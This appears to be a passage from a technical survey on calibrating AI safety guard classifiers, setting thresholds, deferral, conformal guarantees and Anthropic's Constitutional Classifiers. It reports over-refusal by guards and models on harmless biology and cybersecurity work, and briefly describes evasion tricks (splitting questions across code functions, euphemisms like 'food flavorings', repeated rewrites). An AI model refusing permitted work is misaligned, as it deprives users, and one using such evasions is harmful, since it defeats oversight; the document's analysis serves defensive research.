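Batch calibration treats the guard's average score as a bias to remove, even when the average is low because violations are rare. On traffic with an average score of 0.034, it would raise a score of 0.10 to about 0.76, whereas the correction for prevalence would lower it. Liu and colleagues suspect that batch calibration did poorly because their test sets had uneven shares of safe and unsafe items. On HarmBench's prompts, where a high average score is correct, it raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 8.8% to 23.3%.

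#### What the comparison found

The table shows average ECE in percent for some of the guards that Liu and colleagues tested.

| Guard and task | Uncorrected | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 |
| Llama Guard 3, answers | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
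| WildGuard, answers | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
| MD-Judge, answers | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |

Contextual calibration lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) of five of six guards when they classified prompts. When guards classified answers, temperature scaling lowered average ECE for eight of nine, while contextual calibration raised it for seven. Liu and colleagues conclude that no single method solves the problem. Most average ECEs are still above 15% after correction.

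The averages for prompts also overstate how useful both better methods are. They include XSTest, which Liu and colleagues had used to fit the temperature. Without XSTest, temperature scaling lowers Llama Guard's average ECE by 0.7 points instead of 2.2, and slightly raises Llama Guard 3's.

Contextual calibration benefits from the high share of harmful prompts in the benchmarks. Two of the seven prompt datasets contain only harmful prompts, and the method improved Llama Guard 3's calibration on both. On OpenAI's moderation dataset and ToxicChat, which have the lowest shares of unsafe prompts, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 13.9% to 28.3% and from 14.5% to 21.7%. Ordinary traffic has an even lower share of unsafe prompts, so using this method with Llama Guard 3 in deployment would probably make its calibration worse.

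### LLaDA-Guard: which label better explains the text?

In 2026, two teams changed how guards learn instead of adjusting their scores afterwards. Lek and colleagues built LLaDA-Guard, which estimates how likely the text would be if it were unsafe and how likely it would be if it were safe. The difference between the logarithms is the log-likelihood ratio,

r = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe).

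Under the assumption that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, σ(r) is the probability that the text is unsafe.

LLaDA-Guard starts from a masked diffusion model, a language model that learns to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides. To judge an answer, it works as follows:

1. Add the label "unsafe" to the input and hide a random 15% of the answer's tokens, leaving the prompt visible.
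2. Add up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the hidden tokens, and scale the sum up to the length of the answer.
3. Repeat with other random selections, three in all, and average the results.
4. Do the same with the label "safe", and subtract.

Suppose an answer has 40 tokens and the model hides six at a time. If the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens sum to −9.0 on average with "unsafe" and −9.3 with "safe", scaling by 40/6 gives −60 and −62. The log-ratio r is then 2, and the score is 0.88.

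Every token in the answer can affect this score, so a single trigger word should matter less. The training loss has two parts. One rewards the model for predicting the hidden tokens under the correct label, but the other is still the standard loss on the final score, which rewards extreme values.

The equal shares match the training data, where half of the 40,000 examples were unsafe, but not traffic. If 3.4% of traffic were unsafe, a LLaDA-Guard score of 0.90 would mean a probability of about 0.24 that the content is unsafe, again assuming that the content within each class stays the same.

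LLaDA-Guard has a slightly lower average expected calibration error (ECE) than Llama Guard 3 (0.0875 versus 0.0951), but only because of BeaverTails, where it scored 0.142 and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.266. On the other six datasets, Llama Guard 3 has the lower average ECE (0.067 versus 0.079). LLaDA-Guard has a clearer lead in negative log-likelihood (0.33 versus 0.47), which suggests that it makes fewer extremely confident mistakes.

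LLaDA-Guard also depended less on the prompt when judging answers than Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard did. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe prompt and with an unsafe one. The unsafe prompts raised the share of answers flagged by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 21 for Llama Guard 3 and 42 for Qwen3Guard. ShieldGemma's share didn't change because it has separate instructions for judging prompts and answers, which is a much easier remedy.

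It isn't clear how much of the improvement in calibration comes from comparing the two labels. Lek and colleagues also had the same trained model predict the label token directly, which lowered its average F1 by about 4 points, but they don't report that version's ECE. LLaDA-Guard also needs more computation because it makes six estimates per text by default, while an ordinary guard makes one.

### UniGuard: the same case in several formats

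Pham and colleagues designed UniGuard for formats that a guard model hasn't been trained on. They had a language model rewrite 1,000 cases from public safety datasets as conversations, records of an agent using tools, and records of several agents working together. They then retrained the smallest Qwen3Guard, which has 0.6 billion parameters, on these rewrites and the original prompts and answers, about 8,500 texts in total.

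Part of the training loss brings the guard's internal representations of the same case closer together. Another part compares the guard's confidence c on one version with r, the average probability that it gives to the correct label on other versions of the case. The penalty is

0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)².

If the guard has a confidence of 0.95 on an agent record but gives the correct label a probability of only 0.70 on the matching prompt, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.008. If the two numbers are reversed, the penalty is 0.004. Pham and colleagues penalize overconfidence more because a person or a stronger model can still review an uncertain case. The penalty misses some confident mistakes. If the guard is wrong with confidence 0.95 on one version and right with confidence 0.95 on the others, c equals r and the penalty is zero, so only the ordinary classification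 loss corrects the mistake.

The table shows ECE in percent on three benchmarks whose formats or policies were not in the training data. The Thermometer method trains a second model to predict a suitable temperature.

| Version | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 49.2 | 41.4 | 39.5 |
| UniGuard | 7.9 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| UniGuard without the confidence penalty | 26.4 | 38.1 | 25.4 |
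| Temperature scaling instead of the penalty | 22.4 | 20.7 | 12.3 |
| Thermometer instead of the penalty | 9.1 | 12.6 | 9.0 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 35.4 points on average. The confidence penalty accounts for about 22 of those points, but Thermometer also achieved most of that reduction. The other 13 or so came from the rest of the training, which taught the guard to find many of the violations on two of the benchmarks where it had missed nearly all of them. On eight ordinary sets of prompts and answers, UniGuard's calibration was almost the same as the original guard's.

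#### The deferral test

Pham and colleagues also tested whether the scores help decide which cases to pass on for review. They chose a confidence threshold on a development set, requiring the guard to decide at least 80% of cases itself, and used the same threshold on the three benchmarks. Coverage is the share of cases the guard decided, and F1 is measured only on those cases.

| Benchmark | Coverage without penalty | F1 without penalty | Coverage with penalty | F1 with penalty |
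|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 34.1% | 87.5 | 73.3% | 75.0 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 41.9% | 79.9 | 78.4% | 67.2 |
| DynaBench | 40.7% | 85.4 | 75.9% | 82.3 |

With the penalty, coverage stayed close to the intended 80%. For 10,000 records like those in ATBench, reviewers would receive about 2,700 cases instead of 6,600. But the guard's decisions were less accurate, probably in part because it also decided harder cases. The test shows that the threshold carried over better to new formats. Pham and colleagues would have to compare the two versions at equal coverage to find out whether the penalty also made confidence better at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones.

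### What independent tests would add

Both teams tested their own guards. Their ECE figures for the smallest Qwen3Guard on OpenAI's moderation dataset differ by about 24 points, far more than LLaDA-Guard's lead over Llama Guard 3. A third team could run all the guards with the same label mapping and ECE code, which would show how much of each reported gain comes from the test setup.

A labelled random sample of live traffic would be an even better test, since neither team used one. LLaDA-Guard's evaluation covers mainly English benchmarks, and a language model wrote most of UniGuard's training texts, which may have made the agent records simpler than real ones. Testers could also use the same labelled sample to calibrate the older guards with Platt scaling. If Llama Guard 3 then did as well as LLaDA-Guard, an operator would have little reason to compute six estimates per text.

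## Setting thresholds, deferring cases and combining classifiers

If a guard's scores are accurate probabilities, an operator can calculate a threshold from the costs of its two kinds of error. Let p be the probability that a text is unsafe, C_FP the cost of blocking a safe text and C_FN the cost of letting an unsafe one through. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and letting the text through has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

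p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If missing a harmful text is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold is 0.5. If it is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 1/51, or about 0.02. The operator then blocks some texts that are 98% likely to be harmless. This will seem absurd to the people who wrote them, but it follows from treating a miss as so much worse than a false block.

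The rule uses the probability that an item in live traffic is unsafe, so the operator may first have to correct the score for the difference in prevalence between the training data and live traffic. If a guard is trained on data that is 40% unsafe and used on traffic that is 3.4% unsafe, a raw score of about 0.28 corresponds to a corrected probability of 0.02.

### Deferring cases

An operator who can also send texts to a reviewer needs two thresholds. Suppose the loss is 1 for a false block, 50 for a miss and 0.2 for a review, and the reviewer is always right. If p is the probability that a text is unsafe, the expected loss is 50p for passing it and 1 − p for blocking it. Review has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.004 and 0.8, so the system should pass texts below that range and block those above it. Real reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the range worth reviewing.

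Falling back to a weaker model instead of refusing makes a false positive less bad for the user, so the threshold can be lower. If a switch is a fifth as bad for the user as a refusal, and the weaker model can't do the harm in question, the threshold falls from about 0.02 to 0.004, and more users are switched than would have been refused.

There is also a minimum number of cases to defer. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs*, gives a formula for it. If a share μ of a system's outputs is wrong and the operator will tolerate a share α among those it doesn't defer, it has to defer at least

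(μ − α) / (1 − α).

A guard that gets 12% of its verdicts wrong must defer at least 7.4% of cases to bring the error rate on the rest down to 5%. That minimum assumes its confidence ranks every wrong verdict below every right one, so in practice it will have to defer more. The confidence threshold may need resetting for new kinds of input. In UniGuard's deferral test, a threshold chosen on one set of formats could send far more cases to review than intended on another.

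### Is the threshold only a matter of cost?

When scores are calibrated and we know how bad each error is, the cost rule is enough to set the threshold for a single text. It is much less adequate for a deployed guard.

First, how serious a mistake is depends on the category. A 2% chance of swearing and a 2% chance of a nerve agent recipe call for different decisions, and a guard that returns one overall score can't distinguish them. Separate thresholds for each category help, but how serious a mistake is also varies within a category.

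People also disagree about how bad each kind of error is, partly because the errors harm different people. Anthropic justified Fable 5's broad biology blocks at launch by pointing to the potentially catastrophic harm from misuse, but a biologist who is blocked loses a useful tool and gets little of the benefit. A false block can also affect later messages. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that once Claude's filter flags something in a conversation as a violation, it can reject even simple follow-up messages, so researchers have to start again.

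A high estimate of the harm from a miss makes calibration harder to check. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false block, the threshold is a probability of about 0.001 that a text is unsafe. Only about ten in 10,000 texts with that probability are unsafe, so an operator would need a very large labelled sample to tell whether the true rate is 0.001 or 0.002.

Attackers can rewrite a request until it gets through, so texts that score just below the threshold become more dangerous than they were when the operator checked calibration. The cost rule also treats each text separately, which ignores repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through and attempts are independent, someone who makes 200 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Limiting repeated attempts may then help more than lowering the threshold.

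#### Thresholds that leave the costs unstated

Some developers choose thresholds without specifying costs. *Beyond Red-Teaming* describes two such methods, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. One maximizes the Youden index, which is recall plus the share of safe texts that pass, minus one. If the scores rank texts as well as possible, this means blocking every text that is more likely to be unsafe than an average text. An operator who does this implicitly treats a miss as about 28 times as bad as a false block when 3.4% of traffic is unsafe, and 999 times as bad when 0.1% is.

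The other method in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) sets the threshold at the lowest score among the known harmful texts, so the guard catches all of them. It can still miss new ones. If a new harmful text comes from the same source as the 100 known ones, each of the 101 is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance that the new text falls below the threshold is 1 in 101, or about 1%.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

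Conformal risk control extends this reasoning to any tolerated error rate. Suppose an operator wants to miss at most 10% of unsafe texts and has 20 labelled unsafe texts that played no part in training the guard. The lowest three scores are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.23. The operator then does the following:

1. Fix the guard and score all 20 texts.
2. For each possible threshold, count how many of them the guard would miss.
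3. Add one to that count and divide by 21, as if there were one more text and the guard missed it.
4. Choose the highest threshold for which the result is at most 10%.

| Threshold | Texts missed | Share of the 20 | (Missed + 1) / 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below 0.04 | 0 | 0% | 4.8% |
| Just below 0.11 | 1 | 5% | 9.5% |
| Just below 0.23 | 2 | 10% | 14.3% |

With the extra miss, the operator chooses the second row instead of the third. The guard then misses a new unsafe text only if its score is one of the two lowest among the 21, which has a probability of 2/21, or 9.5%.

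This argument depends only on the order of the scores, so it works for any guard, even if it is badly calibrated. It requires the new text and the 20 old ones to be exchangeable, meaning that any of them was equally likely to be the new one. A guard with random scores would also satisfy the guarantee, but it would be useless because it would flag about 90% of all texts, including safe ones.

#### What the guarantee covers

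The 10% limit applies to the average miss rate over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With this set of 20, the true miss rate has about a 39% chance of exceeding 10%. An operator who wants to be 95% sure of staying below 10% needs a stricter test, in which the guard must catch every one of at least 29 unsafe texts.

The choice of denominator also affects what a limit guarantees. *CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to AI agents that operate phone apps, and limits harmful actions as a share of all actions. An agent could meet a 1% limit without any checks if fewer than 1% of its actions were harmful. When unsafe content is rare, the operator should instead limit misses as a share of unsafe texts.

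Setting a threshold that limits the share of unsafe texts missed requires a representative sample of unsafe texts. If 0.1% of outputs are unsafe, finding 20 unsafe texts means labeling about 20,000 randomly sampled outputs. A 1% limit on misses requires at least 99 unsafe texts, or about 99,000 labels. Active learning finds unsafe texts with fewer labels, but those texts aren't exchangeable with the unsafe texts in traffic.

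#### Guards that return only yes or no

Some guards give no score, so they have no threshold to set. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) use a general language model as a guard and choose among sets of written instructions for it instead. One of their two methods generates a pool of instruction sets, tests each on held-out attacks and calculates an upper limit on its true miss rate. Of the sets whose limit is below the target, it picks the one that passes the largest number of harmless requests.

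Testing many candidates raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. To keep the overall chance of error to 5% with 20 candidates, each has to pass at the 0.25% level. If none does, the method returns nothing, which is better than deploying a guard that only looked safe.

#### What calibration adds

Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, tested whether calibration helps when a threshold already has a safety guarantee. Their system decides when a simple model can replace a complex one on tabular data, and is not a guardrail. Recalibration cut the expected calibration error of its scores from 0.18 to 0.06 but changed the share of cases the simple model handled by at most 2.5 percentage points. How well the scores ranked cases mattered more, and calibration mainly made the threshold more stable from sample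 to sample.

The cost rule still requires calibrated scores because it uses the probability that a particular text is unsafe to decide whether to block it. A guarantee that the guard misses at most 10% of unsafe texts doesn't give that probability.

#### ConformalGuard and changes in traffic

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, limit false alarms instead of misses. Their system screens emails for phishing and spam rather than judging model outputs. It compares each new email with 2,000 legitimate ones and calculates

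p-value = (1 + number of legitimate emails that score at least as high) / 2,001.

If 12 of 2,000 legitimate emails score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 13/2,001, or 0.0065. This means that legitimate emails rarely look this suspicious, but it isn't the probability that the email is legitimate. The system clears emails with p-values above 0.10, sends those between 0.01 and 0.10 to an analyst and those between 0.005 and 0.01 to a specialist, and blocks the rest. Staff can reverse a block.

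The table compares a threshold tuned on validation data with the conformal one, at a target false positive rate of 1%.

| Classifier | Distinct scores | Tuned: false positives | Tuned: recall | Conformal: false positives | Conformal: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

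The two language models gave their probabilities in round numbers such as 0.9 and 0.95, which left few places to put a threshold. For GPT-4o, the only threshold that met the target missed more than two fifths of the unwanted emails. Temperature scaling couldn't help, because it left the threshold between the same two scores. Averaging three varied runs gave GPT-4o 105 distinct scores and raised its recall to 73.2%, with 0.5% false positives, but tripled the cost.

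The guarantee failed when the source of the emails changed. Bista and colleagues set BERT's threshold using legitimate emails from Enron and tested it on legitimate emails from another collection, where the false positive rate was 2.1%. Kotte applied thresholds for language model answers to other datasets where errors were more common than the target allowed, and the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases.

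For guards, a limit on false alarms is probably more dependable than a limit on misses. Attackers can change unsafe texts at will, so the next attack won't be exchangeable with the old ones. They would find it much harder to change the harmless texts that everyone else sends. *C-SafeGen* (2026) uses conformal methods to bound the risk of unsafe language model outputs, and its bounds also assume exchangeability.

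### Checks while an answer is being written

A guard that checks every token makes far more checks than one that waits for each sentence, so even a tiny error rate adds up. At a false alarm rate of 0.01% per check, 500 independent checks would wrongly stop

1 − 0.9999^500 = 4.9%

of safe answers. The true rate is lower, because successive checks judge nearly the same text and false alarms cluster in fewer answers. A chapter about a poisoning may score high for 100 tokens in a row, while a cake recipe never does.

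The guard also has to classify each token without access to later tokens. According to *FreoStream* (2026), this causes the guard to block sensitive but harmless answers and to miss jailbreaks.

Smoothing reduces false alarms caused by single tokens. Cunningham and colleagues trained a classifier to average its logits over the last 16 tokens. If 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 6, the spike alone would give a score of 0.998, but the average logit of −3.4 gives a score of 0.03. Smoothing also delays detection. If harmful tokens with a logit of 3 follow a run of tokens at −4, the average takes ten tokens to rise above zero. In use, Cunningham and colleagues replace the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so the system stores only one number.

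Training such a classifier is also difficult because each conversation has only one label. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. The standard loss pushes the score for that paragraph towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token in proportion to e^z, where z is the smoothed logit. A token with a logit of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a logit of −4. A low score on the shared paragraph therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, but a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation adds a lot.

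### Constitutional Classifiers++

In January 2026, Anthropic published a guard system that combines these techniques with two others. Its 2025 predecessor used separate input and output classifiers, which attackers had found ways to exploit. They could split a harmful question across several functions in a program and ask the model to reassemble it. They could also have the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings", so that its answer looked harmless when read without the question.

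Anthropic's researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which evaluates an answer together with its conversation. This roughly halved the number of serious vulnerabilities per attack attempt, though the comparison is based on 13 vulnerabilities in one system and two in the other. It also increased the computation required by 50%.

#### A cheap first stage

To reduce computation, a lighter classifier screens every exchange first and passes only suspicious ones to the stronger classifier. A false alarm at this stage uses some extra computation but doesn't itself cause a refusal, so the lighter classifier's threshold can be low. In the first version, the lighter classifier used about a third as much computation as the stronger one and passed on about 10% of traffic. Together they therefore used about 1/3 + 1/10, or 43%, of the computation needed to run the stronger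 classifier on everything.

The strong classifier can't catch unsafe exchanges that the first stage clears, because it never receives them. Suppose 20 of 10,000 exchanges are unsafe. The first stage clears 9,450, including two unsafe ones, and the second clears 528 of the remaining 550, including one unsafe one. Only 0.02% of the exchanges cleared by the first stage are unsafe, compared with 0.19% for the second, yet the first stage accounts for two of the three misses. A stage's error rate among the exchanges it clears is therefore different from its contribution to the total error. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, make the same distinction for chains of models that answer questions. They measure each stage's errors as a share of all queries, so that the stages' contributions add up to the total.

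#### Linear probes

The final version's first stage is a linear probe on the hidden states from every layer of the protected model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token when the protected model has 27 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion operations for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

The probe's mistakes also overlapped less with those of the separate classifier than two separate classifiers' mistakes did with each other, so combining the two worked better than using either alone. When the probe escalates an exchange, the final logit is

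z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

If the probe gives a logit of 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined logit is −0.25, or a score of 0.44. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

For most of the comparisons, the researchers set thresholds so that each classifier refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how many attacks got through. Choosing 0.1% still requires a judgement about how to weigh refusals against missed attacks, but nobody has to quantify the harm from a weapon.

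#### Cost and refusals

| System | Computing cost (previous design = 100) | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The published 40-fold reduction in computation for the final system is relative to the exchange classifier, the design that used the most computation. Relative to the previous design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Part of the reduction comes from a newer second-stage model rather than the architecture, and that model alone cut computation by a factor of three.

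The improvement in refusals is also smaller than it may look. The final system refused about a third less than the previous design, which refused 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues ran their comparison. Anthropic describes a drop of 87% because it uses the 0.38% reported in 2025 as the baseline. Two intermediate versions refused even less than the final system.

The final system's probe escalated about 5.5% of production traffic, and the system refused 0.05% of queries, or roughly one in 110 escalated exchanges. In its summary, Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but it covers all queries. In more than 1,700 hours of adversarial testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all the target questions.

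### False blocks in deployment

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the classifier affected under 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varied widely by subject. That month, an informal test on the site seconds0.pages.dev gave the model 120 harmless academic questions, and the classifier blocked 43 of them (36%). It blocked every question on high-school biology and 73% of those on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test was small and predates the August update that sharply reduced biology blocks, but its pattern matches Anthropic's account of the launch.

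Anthropic's safety margin consists of harmless requests that it deliberately blocks, and widening it corresponds to lowering the threshold in the cost rule. After the August update, Anthropic still diverted dual-use questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and said that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports the same biology safeguards as for Fable 5. In cybersecurity, the company chose a wider safety margin because the model is more capable, and expected to keep blocking some harmless work. The card reports that the safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but trigger more often than Opus 5's, though its summary gives no rates for either comparison. All users can search source code for vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1, which was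 not the case with Fable 5.

Some false refusals come from the model itself rather than a guard, so raising the guard's threshold wouldn't remove them. For example, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refused harmless cybersecurity requests in coding tests more often than Sonnet 4.6 did.

It can be hard to explain why a guard blocked a particular request. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026) describes a request for Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run when a programmer saves or shares code. The guard blocked the request as a cybersecurity violation.

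#### What blocked users can do

A user can start a new conversation, which helps if earlier messages caused the block, or switch to a less restricted model. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic advised developers to have their software detect blocks, retry with the older Sonnet 4 and log each case, and to report mistakes to support. The logs help developers find patterns in the blocks, but they don't include unsafe answers that the guard missed.

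Professionals can apply for looser safeguards through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program for biology and its Cyber Verification Program for security work. Anthropic says that all users can review code for security, fix known flaws and sort security alerts, but that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or tests of whether an exploit works.

The cost rule supports treating verified users differently. Suppose 5% of people who send a certain request intend harm and the blocking threshold is 2%, so the system should block the request. If verification reduces the odds of harmful intent by a factor of ten, the probability falls to about 0.5%, and the system should allow the same request.

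Verification doesn't help everyone the guard wrongly blocks. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form excluded organizations whose contracts prevent Anthropic from keeping their data. Since October 6, the cybersecurity program has had three levels of access, but Anthropic doesn't offer it on the free plan.
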